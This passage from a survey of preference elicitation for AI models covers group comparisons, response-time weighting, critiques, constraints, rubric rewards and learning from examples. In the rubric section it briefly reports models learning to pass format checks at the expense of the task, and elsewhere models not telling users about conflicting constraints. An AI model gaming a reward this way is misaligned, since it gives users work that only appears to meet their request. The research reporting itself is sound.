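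Participants produced 86.7% more pairwise preferences in the same time with groups than with single clips. Everyone had the same instructions about what counted as good hopping, so Kompatscher and colleagues could also measure the error rate, which was 10.8% with groups and 12.8% with single clips. The robots trained on group comparisons scored 60.9% higher on average, but with only ten participants this difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants found the group interface more useful but harder to use, and one of the most successful called it "more cognitively demanding".

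The 86.7% refers to pairs, not judgments. When a user compares a group of eight clips with a group of five, the system generates eight pairs, so the effort saved depends on whether those pairs are as useful as eight separate choices. A simulation by Kompatscher and colleagues suggests that they may not be. With the same number of pairs, robots trained on group comparisons suggested by the system performed worse than robots trained on ordinary pairwise choices. When a simulated user chose the groups, the robots did somewhat better than with pairwise choices, but not significantly. That user could see the true quality of every clip, which a real user can't. Generating every possible pair from two groups (40 for groups of eight and five) often left training stuck on a mediocre solution.

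The method probably suits short videos better than text, because a person can take in several clips of a falling robot at a glance but has to read essays one by one. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend fewer than 200 items per round and doubt that their display would scale to language models.

### Recording the strength of a preference

A system can keep pairwise comparisons and also record how strong each preference is. The simplest way is to ask whether the winner is slightly or much better. The traveller would say that B is slightly better than A and much better than C. This method assumes that she can judge the size of a difference and uses "slightly" and "much" consistently, so it has some of the weaknesses of ratings.

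Response time is a less demanding signal, since people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. But it also depends on how quickly someone reads and how long the answers are. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups of similar choices, such as those by the same annotator. It uses only the order of the times, so it needs to assume only that, within a group, a faster choice means a stronger preference.

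Suppose the traveller picks B over C in one second and B over A in four. ResponseRank puts the two choices in order of strength, then adds an imaginary choice with a strength of zero at the end. Call the difference in score between B and C s₁, and the difference between B and A s₂. The model gives this order the probability

exp(s₁) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1] × exp(s₂) / [exp(s₂) + 1].

The first fraction is the probability that B over C comes first, and the second is the probability that B over A comes before the imaginary choice. With the true differences, 7 and 1, their product is 73%. If the reward model swapped the differences, placing A far behind B and C close behind B, the product would be 0.25%, and training would strongly penalize that mistake. The Bradley–Terry model gives the two labels a probability of 73% in both cases. The times therefore show that A is better than C, although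 the traveller never compared them. When a group contains only one choice, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry, so developers can mix choices with and without times.

In simulations where response times did reflect strength of preference, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry with 61–83% as much data. Results on real data were less encouraging. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language model answers, and tested the reward models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2.

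| Measure of strength | What it assumes | Result on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Faster choices are stronger | Poor |
| "Slight" or "clear" label | People judge and report strength consistently | 0.6 points better than Bradley–Terry, not significant |
| Agreement among four annotators | People agree more when the difference is larger | 3.0 points better |

Response time may have failed because MultiPref's annotators also had to give reasons and judge several qualities separately, which took extra time. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest trying response time on simpler tasks. They attribute the small gain from labels partly to noise in what people report and partly to the method, which can learn only from groups that contain both labels. The method also discards ties, although a tie is good evidence of a weak preference.

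Agreement worked best, but it is the least useful measure for the traveller. It requires several people to judge the same pair, and their unanimity doesn't show how much she cares. Agreement and response time would both exaggerate how much people care about a €1 saving on trip A, because nearly everyone would take it at once. The traveller would call the cheaper trip slightly better. Her label is noisier in practice, but it is the only one of the three measures that describes the size of the difference rather than how easy the choice was. An amount of money, as in Whitfill and Slocum's experiment, is more precise. She would pay up to €50 extra to take B instead of A, and up to €350 to avoid C. Amounts are harder to give for other kinds of preference, since few people could put a price on a better joke in a toast.

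## What does a written critique add, and how much of it survives training?

When the traveller picked A over D, her assistant had to guess why. If she writes "D arrives too late" instead, the assistant can tell that arrival time decided the choice, so it can leave that choice out and estimate r from her others.

The critique also applies to trips she hasn't seen. Suppose a new trip costs €200, takes six hours and arrives at 22:00. On price and time alone, its utility is −10, far above B's −21. The assistant can still reject it, because someone who finds 21:00 too late will presumably also find 22:00 too late. It can't tell whether 19:00 would be acceptable, because she didn't say how much earlier she needs to arrive.

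Medlar, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Critiquing-based Modeling of Subjective Preferences*, treat such remarks as intervals. If a player calls a game character too slow at a certain speed, the best speed for that player is higher. To test how demanding this kind of feedback is, they asked 60 people at a conference whether a jar held more or fewer jelly beans than a random number, then asked them to guess the total. Forty-seven found the first question easier. Pooling each kind of answer over everyone gave similar estimates (455 and 466, when the jar held 568). A single traveller can't pool her critiques with other people's, but she also benefits from not having to name a number.

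### What a critique can contain

"D arrives too late" identifies a fault. The traveller could add why this matters, "I have an appointment at six", which lets the assistant set the limit at 18:00 and drop it if she no longer has the appointment. She could name a remedy, "take B", which settles tonight's booking but won't help much next month. Or she could state a general rule, "always get me there an hour before an appointment", which could also serve as an item in a rubric. Many real critiques contain none of these and amount to "this is wrong".

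In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much a critique's content matters when a model revises an answer. They took good answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming and maths, and had a language model plant errors in them. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts was changed to delete every account. The same model wrote three critiques of each faulty answer. Two other models, or copies of models, then tried to improve the answer with or without a critique.

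| What the critique contained | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B, a small model |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 86% | 49% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What the problem was | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

Even telling the model "this is wrong" helped, probably because it made the model check its work. Naming the problem helped more, and the small model improved most when told how to fix it. But each of these errors had one correct fix, which a model could often find without help. A model couldn't infer the traveller's appointment from the trip list, so mentioning it should help more than these figures suggest.

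### Where a critique can go

Suppose she writes, "D arrives too late, I have an appointment at six." How much of her critique survives depends on how the system uses it.

| Use of the critique | What remains |
|---|---|
| The model reads it and revises the answer | The whole sentence, for as long as the chat continues |
| The system stores a note | Whatever the note includes, perhaps only "prefers early arrivals" |
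| The developer turns it into a score | D was a bad answer |
| The developer trains the model on the revised answer | B was a good answer to the original request |
| The developer uses it to judge individual words | "D" was the wrong word, and the rest of the answer was acceptable |

Having the model read the critique and revise its answer loses the least information, provided the model can do it. Many models' inability to do so was once a serious obstacle. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) gave models a sentence with up to ten offensive words and asked them to remove up to three specific ones. Only the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded more than a negligible share of the time. The model in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment has only eight billion parameters but could use much subtler criticism.

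A note lasts longer but can cause new problems. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that use language as feedback, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) distinguish between storing raw records and storing rules distilled from them. They warn that bad notes spread mistakes to later tasks and that old ones can mislead when circumstances change. For example, a note such as "no arrivals after 18:00" would still rule out D next month, when the traveller has no appointment.

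Turning the critique into a score discards the most information. The developer learns that D was bad, as with a thumbs-down, but the data no longer include the arrival time.

### Training on the revised answer

The oldest of these training methods uses the critique to produce a better answer, then discards the critique. In the version from *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), the model answers a request, someone criticises the answer, and the model revises it. If the revision is better, training makes the model more likely to give it in response to the original request. The traveller's assistant would learn to answer "find me a cheap, quick trip" with B, without learning that she had an appointment. For anyone without one, D is the better answer.

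Developers can avoid this by leaving the critique in the training input. Tayal and colleagues describe a 2024 method, ALT, that does this, so the model can learn how a given criticism should change an answer. They also warn that the model may learn to obey every critique, including mistaken ones. If the traveller misread the timetable and called B late, such a model might drop B without checking.

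The strongest recent results come from Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. They wanted a model to give better first answers, since users would rather not have to criticise anything. Their first method works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at a task.
2. A critic comments on each attempt.
3. The model revises each attempt with the comment in view.
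4. A scorer grades the first attempts and the revisions.
5. Training makes each revision more likely as a first answer if it scored above the average first attempt, and less likely if it scored below.

Suppose one of four first attempts is correct, so their average score is 0.25. Measured against that average, a correct revision counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25. If all four revisions are correct and training instead measures them against their own average, each gets 1 − 1 = 0 and the model learns nothing, even though the critic has just shown it how to solve the task.

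The second method trains the model to predict the critic's comment on each attempt. A comment identifies what went wrong even when the model always fails, which is when a score of zero is nearly useless. A model trained this way can also criticise its own answers later. The method seems indirect, though, because predicting "you contradicted yourself in step three" doesn't produce a correct step three.

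Song and colleagues added each method to ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the results with training on scores alone. The table shows the quality of first answers, which were produced without a critique.

| Test | Before training | Scores only | With revisions | With predicted critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles | 6% | 37% | 80% | 88% |
| MATH500, maths problems | 38% | 53% | 55% | 57% |
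| LitBench, stories scored from 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gain in maths was small here, but it reached eight points with a different set of training problems. Song and colleagues also tested whether the words of the critique mattered or only the chance to try again. The first method did clearly worse when they replaced each comment with "Your previous answer was incorrect" (or "correct"). When they trained a model to score well over both attempts, without either of their methods, its first answers were about as good as those of a model trained with scores alone. So being able to use a critique doesn't mean that a model will learn from it.

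*Critique-GRPO* (2025) reports a related result. After reinforcement learning on scores, models still failed some problems in all four attempts. Each of three kinds of critique let them solve some of these problems: a bare verdict, a verdict with the correct final answer, and a step-by-step evaluation. Success with the second kind is less surprising because it reveals the answer.

These results are good evidence that critiques can teach a model, but weaker evidence that they convey preferences. Song and colleagues' critic was Qwen3-235B, a far larger model than the one they trained, so its comments could have passed on skill that the smaller model lacked. Puzzles and maths problems have correct answers that don't depend on who is asking. Stories are closer to a matter of taste, but a language model scored those too. None of the experiments had a critic that knew something about a user's circumstances,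 such as an appointment, that the model didn't.

### Assigning credit to particular words

A single score for a long answer treats every sentence alike, even if only one is bad. One remedy is to use the critique to score each passage separately. Song and colleagues mention a 2025 method of this kind and object that it still reduces the critique to numbers. That is true, but the separate scores preserve the location of the fault.

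Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, get such numbers from the model itself, without a separate scorer. They take a real conversation and ask how likely the model was to write each word of its answer, first given the request alone and then given the request together with the user's next message. The credit for a word is

credit = ln(probability with the user's reply / probability without it).

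Suppose the assistant wrote "Take D, it's the fastest", and the traveller replied that D arrives too late. If the reply lowers the probability of "D" at that point from 60% to 3%, the credit is ln(0.05), or about −3. If the probability of "Take" stays at 50%, its credit is zero. Training then makes "D" much less likely and leaves "Take" alone. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

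In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks for a yes or no and gets "YES, water is wet". The user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Training on this complaint is useful for everyone, because the request already contained the rule that the model broke. But the traveller's complaint adds a fact that her request lacked, so training on it makes the model less likely to suggest D to people who send the same request but have the whole evening free.

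Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT models, so the follow-up messages came from people. Qwen3-8B rose from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions and from 49.3% to 51.9% on a general test of answer quality. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained eight points on the answer-quality test but lost about one on hard programming and maths questions. These figures compare each model with itself before training, so they don't measure how much more the users' words helped than a plain positive or negative label would have. The researchers also report that the method can adapt a model to one person's preferences, but they tested this with simulated users.

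### How people criticise answers in practice

Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a dataset in which 3.89% of about a million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in the second message of 30 of them.

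Much of this difference comes from what Liu and colleagues counted. All 34 of their conversations went beyond one exchange, while many people ask a single question and leave. They also count rephrased requests and requests for missing details as feedback. Automatic detection is another problem, because when they had GPT-4o-mini label complete conversations, it found only 36% of the messages they had labelled as feedback. People who continue a conversation seem to react often to the last answer but rarely critique it explicitly.

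The critiques users do write tend to be vague. Sharma and colleagues quote "The flow is not natural" and "wrong". To find out why, they interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used chat assistants for complex work. Some struggled to find the words, including one who said, "I know what I want, but I don't have the right adjectives." Many repeated the request or started a new chat, and several fixed the text by hand because that was quicker, so they wrote no critique. Inexperienced users often didn't know that they could give feedback.

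People stop criticising partly because it takes effort, but also when it doesn't work, for example when the assistant apologises and repeats the same answer. Someone who expects to need seven messages for a good result may reasonably give up after two.

A better interface can help users give feedback. Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, which lets users attach comments to highlighted passages and can ask them to clarify vague complaints. In a study with 20 people, they report that users gave more frequent and better feedback than with ChatGPT. But participants had to spend at least 20 minutes on each writing task, which is longer than people spend on most requests.

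### Does training on users' feedback help?

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of users' complaints improves training. For each conversation containing a complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new answer, either from the original request alone or from the request and the complaint together. The researchers then trained two older seven-billion-parameter models on 20,000 such answers from each of two collections of conversations.

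Using the complaints raised scores in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests. One explanation in the paper is that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when the request is already complete. For example, an assistant that has learned from many travellers to avoid late arrivals might pass over D even when the user asks for the fastest trip at any hour.

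Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the evaluation instead. They looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. When the errors had been planted, it chose the corrected answer 55% of the time for revisions by Gemini 3 Flash and 81% for those by the weaker Qwen3-8B. In real conversations the figures were 34% and 54%. The judge could recognise the planted errors when nothing else differed, picking the original answer over the faulty version at least 96% of the time, but it often missed the correction when the revisions also differed in style.

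For real conversations, a simpler explanation is that the judge was given the user's request but not the complaint. Anyone who knows only that the traveller wants a cheap, quick trip will prefer D to B, and would be right if there were no appointment. Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When their scoring model was given only the request, it scored the answer written with the complaint in view higher than the one written without it 19% of the time. When it was also given the complaint, this rose to 48%. That is still no better than ignoring the complaint, so the judge's missing information can't explain all of the disappointing result.

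The figures from real conversations should also be treated with caution because it is hard to tell whether a revision solved the user's problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to judge this, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). Together with Kleine Buening and colleagues' modest gains, the evidence suggests that ordinary complaints can improve a model, but that the benefit depends heavily on the method and on which complaints the developer uses.

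### This trip or every trip?

A critique covers only what its writer noticed and thought worth mentioning. Suppose D also leaves at five in the morning. The traveller has no reason to mention this once she has seen the arrival time. If the assistant then finds a similar trip that leaves at five and arrives at 17:30, she may reject it too, and the assistant will wrongly conclude that she has changed her mind.

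The scope of a critique is also often unclear. If she says that A is "too long", she may mean that 14 hours is too long for this trip, for any work trip, or for any journey. Developers also have to work out whether other people would want the same change. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. An assistant should probably remember this for that person, but a developer shouldn't train the model to make everyone's pasta vegan. The researchers had a language model sort real feedback in this way, and it judged that only 47.9% should apply to all users who ask the same question. A human reviewer checked a sample of its verdicts and agreed with 86% of them.

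The traveller's assistant could ask whether "too long" applies only to this trip, which she can answer in a word. If it has to guess, a narrow reading is usually safer, because a mistake then means she has to repeat herself, which is annoying but easy to notice. If the assistant reads her too broadly, it will leave long trips off her list from then on, including the train holiday she would have chosen, and she may never find out.

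## When does a constraint or a rubric express a preference better?

If the traveller writes "arrive by 18:00" instead of "D arrives too late", the assistant can reject every later arrival, including one at 19:00, which her critique didn't rule out. A comparison covers only two candidates. If her deadline could be any of eight hours, she would need three well-chosen comparisons to convey it, and the assistant would first have to infer that it should vary the arrival time.

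A program can check this constraint by comparing two times, without knowing anything else about her tastes. Other constraints are harder to check. "No dodgy bus companies" also excludes a whole class of trips, but someone has to judge which companies are dodgy.

### A preference written as a limit

Suppose she has no fixed budget and simply likes low prices, but writes "under €450". Together with the deadline, this removes B and leaves A and C. The best remaining trip is A, with a utility of −22 instead of −21, so she loses little. But suppose another punctual trip costs €460 and takes eight hours. Its utility is −17.2, so it is worth €240 more to her than A, but the assistant discards it because it is €10 over the limit.

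The assistant could reduce the damage by mentioning near misses, such as "one trip is €10 over your limit and six hours faster than A". Her reply would also show whether she meant the limit to be strict.

### Three ways to state a trade-off

To express price as a preference rather than a limit, she has to explain how it trades off against time. She could give weights, a priority order or target levels, but each can lead to the wrong trip, even among the four that arrive in time.

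| What she writes | How the assistant reads it | What it books |
|---|---|---|
| "Price matters twice as much as time" | €100 counts as much as two hours | B |
| "Price matters twice as much as time" | Price gets two-thirds of the weight, on scales from worst to best | A |
| "Price first, then time" | Time only breaks ties | C |
| "Time first, then price" | Price only breaks ties | B |
| "About €450 and ten hours" | Small misses are acceptable | A or B |

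*Weights* mean nothing without units. In the second row, the assistant scores each quality from 0 for the worst trip on the list to 1 for the best. On those scales, the traveller should give price 38% of the weight and time 62%, because the cheapest trip saves €400 over the most expensive, which is worth eight hours to her, and the fastest saves 13 hours over the slowest. If E sells out, the correct weights become 32% and 68% even though her preferences haven't changed, and few people would think to make that adjustment.

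A *priority order* needs no numbers, but it rules out trade-offs. With price first, no amount of time saved can make up for a single extra euro. Putting time first happens to give the right answer here, but it would also make her pay €2,000 for a trip five minutes faster than B.

*Target levels* are easy to name, but if A misses the time target by four hours and B misses the price target by €150, the assistant still needs r to decide which miss is worse. She also can't set useful targets without knowing what is available. Every punctual trip meets targets of €700 and 22 hours, and none meets targets of €300 and eight hours.

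Dutta and colleagues point out that multi-criteria decision aiding, a branch of operations research that helps people make choices involving several criteria, assumes that people form their preferences during the process. The weight someone gives a criterion at the start may therefore be only a first guess.

### Turning words into constraints for a solver

Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *I Want It That Way*, built a meeting scheduler called MeetMate that lets people state constraints and priorities in ordinary language. They first asked 64 employees of a large technology company to keep a diary of the meetings they scheduled. The diaries contained 211 preferences about suggested times. Just over half concerned the time or day, but others depended on picking up a child, having a break between meetings or knowing which colleagues had to attend, so a form with fixed fields could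 hardly cover them all.

MeetMate therefore uses a form only for the attendees, the length of the meeting and the period to search. The rest happens in a chat:

1. A language model reads each message and decides whether to add, remove or reprioritise a constraint.
2. For a new constraint, another prompt checks whether the system has the necessary data.
3. If it does, the model writes a short Python function that accepts or rejects any proposed time.
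4. A solver scores every possible time by adding up the weights of the constraints it satisfies, then suggests times with high scores.

The system keeps an ordered list of constraints and chooses the weights itself, so that each constraint outweighs all those below it combined. With four constraints, weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 would work, because 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1. The language model uses the user's wording to place each constraint in the list. In one example, "need" puts a constraint first and "if possible" puts one fourth.

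Lawless and colleagues tested the translation step on preferences from the diaries. GPT-4's functions ran 97% of the time. When the functions ran, 96% of the meeting times they accepted satisfied the preference, and they accepted 94% of all the meeting times that satisfied it. The check for necessary data was less reliable, at about 80% accuracy.

Ten people then tried the system on tasks that Lawless and colleagues had mostly made difficult on purpose. They liked being able to write freely, but the language model made 14 errors. In one case it turned "after 11am" into a function that accepted only times before 11. A solver follows such a function exactly, so it will keep excluding the times the user wants. Another user asked to meet between two and three because it would be sunny, and the system rejected the request for lack of weather data, although it needed only the hours. Participants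 couldn't see the functions or the priority list, so they had to guess what had gone wrong, and one restated the same preference four ways.

The study used GPT-3, and current models should reverse fewer inequalities. But "afternoon" will still be ambiguous, even with a better model. The system took it to begin at noon, and a user took it to begin at one. The system has to ask the user, or at least show its interpretation.

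People also mention exceptions to a constraint only when the exceptions occur to them. One participant wanted a 15-minute break after two hours of back-to-back meetings, then said the break wouldn't be necessary if one of those meetings only required listening. Several participants preferred to see more than one suggestion, partly because a compromise might be good enough. This supports showing options that narrowly miss a constraint instead of silently discarding them.

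### How many constraints can a model obey?

A solver is useful when the candidates already exist, as with trips and meeting times. If the user wants a report or a speech, the model usually has to satisfy the constraints as it writes.

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list of up to 500. With 500 words, the best models reached 68% accuracy. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* (2026). Newer models included all 500 words, and GPT-5.5 included about 99% of a 5,000-word list. Arize's test was informal and had few runs, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

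However, including a word is an easy constraint. The model can meet it at any point in the text, whereas a word limit applies until the last sentence. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 36 kinds of constraint, including exact word counts, banned letters and sentences in alphabetical order. Each prompt contained one to 12 constraints, and a program checked the results. GPT-5.5 did best, but when given seven constraints, it satisfied all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the models fell below half with three or fewer.

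Much of this decline comes from multiplying probabilities. If a model satisfies each constraint with probability p, and its failures are independent, it satisfies all k constraints with probability pᵏ. A model that satisfies each one 90% of the time will satisfy all of seven constraints only 48% of the time. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, so the constraints mostly didn't interfere with each other. Having the model plan first didn't help. Letting it try five times and counting any fully correct answer allowed it to handle only one or two more constraints.

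Many of these constraints are contrived, such as writing a palindromic sentence, so the limit of seven doesn't apply to ordinary wishes about a speech, though the arithmetic still does. A user who cares about one constraint far more than the others should check that one herself or have a program check it.

Constraints that arrive during a conversation are no easier to follow. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed up to three format constraints in conversations with four to ten user messages. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every constraint in 48.4% of the tasks. Adding constraints lowered the scores, but lengthening the conversation had no detectable effect, and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones. This differs from Laban and Hayashi's finding that models perform worse when a request arrives in pieces. In their study, models had to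 assemble the task from fragments, whereas each constraint in *ComplexIF* made sense on its own.

It may help to say which part of a document a constraint applies to. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write documents, with constraints attached either to particular sections or to the whole text. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 with sections and 0.71 without them, even though the documents without sections had far fewer constraints. This isn't a general rule, because the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways and the small model GPT-5 nano did better without sections. Nested constraints are harder to follow. On *IFHierBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 fully satisfied 53.7% of prompts overall, but only 35.3% of those with three levels of nesting.

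### When the constraints contradict each other

Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that a strong model had solved in at least one of eight attempts, so models that failed them had failed to obey. Sometimes, though, no option meets every constraint. Suppose the traveller asks for a trip that costs under €450, takes at most ten hours and arrives by 18:00, but no trip on her list qualifies. The assistant books B if it drops the price limit, A if it drops the ten-hour limit, and D if it drops the deadline. She could accept either A or B.

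The assistant should tell her about the conflict and ask which constraint can go. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this by adding contradictions to 100 detailed instructions, such as asking for exactly five sentences and for at least ten. When asked whether an instruction contained a conflict, Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well, with an F1 score of 87.3%, which accounts for both missed conflicts and false alarms. When it was given the instruction as a task, it mentioned the conflict in only 45% of cases. GPT-4o answered without mentioning a conflict in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts. A model may therefore be able to recognise a conflict and still not tell the user, who will probably think that it ignored her.

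She also can't assume that the model will drop the constraint she cares about least when constraints conflict. Vasileva also gave the 15 models 444 impossible prompts. Told to avoid the letter "e" and include the word "telephone", the models tended to include the word and never avoided the letter. All the models shared such priorities, which depended on the kind of constraint, not on anything the user had said about its importance.

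### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric can give partial credit to a candidate that fails one criterion. It can also cover qualities that a program can't check, provided a person or a language model can judge them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model on medical and scientific questions. In the most direct version of their method:

1. A language model reads a question and a good reference answer, then writes between seven and 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
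2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A second language model, the judge, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
4. The weights of the criteria that an answer meets, divided by the total weight, give its score.
5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Gunjal and colleagues weight essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and avoiding pitfalls at 0.9. Applying these weights to the traveller's three wishes gives the following scores.

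| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives by 18:00 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Costs under €450 | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Takes at most ten hours | 0.7 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The rubric ranks D last, but it gives B and C the same score, even though she would hate C. It also doesn't treat the deadline as a hard constraint, even though the deadline is labeled essential. If she added a refundable fare as another important criterion and only D met it, D would score 0.68 and the others 0.55, so the assistant would book the trip that misses her appointment. To prevent this, the assistant has to filter out trips that miss the deadline before it adds up any scores.

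In training, rubrics worked better than asking a judge for an overall rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The relative gain was up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. These gains came from a version in which the judge read the criteria and then gave one overall rating. Using a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion did less well, and Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as potentially brittle, though easier to interpret.

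A further experiment on HealthBench separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| What the judge used | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric and a reference answer each added about eight points, and together they added 12. However, HealthBench also uses rubrics for scoring, and the main comparison used the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, in training and testing, so the model may partly have learned what that judge scores highly. This objection doesn't apply to GPQA-Diamond, whose questions have fixed answers, but the gain there was smaller.

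Xu and colleagues found that replacing one judge with another moved a model's score on rubric tasks by five to nine points but hardly changed the ranking of models. Judges' scores are therefore more reliable for choosing between models than for telling a user whether her speech meets a criterion.

### What a rubric leaves out

Training a model on a rubric rewards only the qualities that the rubric lists. The three criteria above would give full marks to a trip with a four-minute connection. Goldstein and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained models on an earlier dataset that rewarded only wording and format. The models often learned to pass the checks at the expense of the task. In the researchers' own dataset, criteria about what each section must contain account for most of the score, so a well-formatted document without that content scores close to zero. Models trained on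 it did this much less. Developers can also combine rubrics with answers that a program can verify. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which this combination did better than either alone.

Longer rubrics cover more, but a weighted sum still treats every criterion separately. A bed matters a lot to the traveller on a 14-hour trip and not at all on a two-hour one, yet the criterion "has a bed" adds the same score to both. She could write "has a bed if the trip lasts overnight", but she would have to think of every such combination and write a criterion for it. A general rubric is no substitute. Gunjal and colleagues got worse results when they used the same criteria for every question.

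Someone also has to choose the weights. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a language model chose the labels and the researchers chose the numbers, so the weights didn't represent any particular user's trade-offs. Removing the labels changed the score only slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. A good medical answer can often meet most of its criteria at once, so their relative weights hardly matter, but the traveller has to give something up. If she raises the weight on price from 0.7 to 0.8, A and C rank highest, and if she raises the weight on time instead, B and E do. She may not know which number is right, but she could look at the ranking her rubric produces, and if B and C tied, she would know the rubric needs work.

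## What can a system learn from examples and from the user's own edits?

Rubrics only help people who can name their criteria. The traveller may struggle to describe the tone she wants for a toast at a colleague's retirement, but she can paste in a toast she gave last year. The assistant can pick up her rhythm, layout and kind of joke from it. If she has no old toast, she can let the assistant write one and change what she dislikes.

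### What an example leaves open

A single example is consistent with many rules. Suppose a user wants a toast for a colleague she barely knows and gives the assistant a toast she gave last year, which has 300 words, starts with a joke and mentions golf. This example doesn't show which of these features she wants again. If she adds a toast from her sister's wedding that has the same length and also starts with a joke but doesn't mention golf, the assistant can leave out golf. But she was close to the people in both toasts, so the examples don't show whether she wants a joke about the colleague. More examples help most when they differ in the features she doesn't care about.

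To infer r from past bookings, the assistant also needs information about the other trips she could have booked. Suppose she paid €420 last year for a ten-hour trip. If the alternatives were 12 hours for €380 and nine hours for €500, her choice implies that r is between 1.25 and 5. If it was the only trip left, the assistant can't infer anything about r from her booking. The assistant may have the receipt but probably not last year's timetable.

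### Learning from a few examples

A developer can put a user's examples in the prompt or train the model on them. Training normally takes about a thousand examples, far more than one person will provide. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, describe a method called DITTO that needs fewer than ten. It assumes that the user's own text is better than anything the model would write, which turns each example into many comparisons:

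1. The model trains briefly on the examples.
2. It writes several answers of its own to the request behind each example.
3. Training with DPO makes the examples more likely and the model's own answers less likely.
4. The updated model writes new answers and the cycle repeats. A few comparisons also treat a later version's answers as better than an earlier version's.

Seven examples with ten model answers each provide 70 comparisons per cycle, and the user doesn't have to judge any of them. Each comparison assumes that the user's example is better than the model's answer, which may be wrong if she wrote the example in a hurry.

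Shaikh and colleagues first tested DITTO on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 authors, using seven texts from each for training. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs sounded more like the author, and DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with other methods. The researchers then asked 16 people, many of them PhD students familiar with prompting, for four example emails each. The participants compared emails on new topics without knowing which method had produced them.

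| Model and what it had from the user | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, only the task | 27.3% |
| GPT-4, a prompt the participant wrote and refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, the four examples in its prompt | 51.6% |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary training on the examples | 55.5% |
| Mistral 7B, DITTO | 68.8% |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that users struggle to put their preferences into prompts. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The second and third rows are the fairest comparison between describing preferences and giving examples, because both use GPT-4. Each method took part in 128 comparisons, so the examples won 66 and the prompts 60, a small difference for a study with 16 people. DITTO's larger lead shows that training on examples works well, but the participants' prompts were used without comparable training.

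One person provided four examples and also made 500 choices between pairs of emails written by Mistral. Training on the four examples with DITTO worked much better than training on the 500 choices. In theory, comparisons can narrow down preferences further than demonstrations, but only if the person can compare any two possible options. She could compare only emails that Mistral had written, and both emails in a pair could be equally unlike anything she would write, so the model couldn't learn from her choice what was missing.

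Training with DITTO on seven examples took 15 minutes, compared with two minutes for ordinary training, and the models lost some of their other skills. When asked for a program, they often answered, "I have no idea how to write code." Switching off the trained add-on for such requests solved this. GPT-4 and Mistral 7B are also old models, and current ones may imitate examples in a prompt much better.

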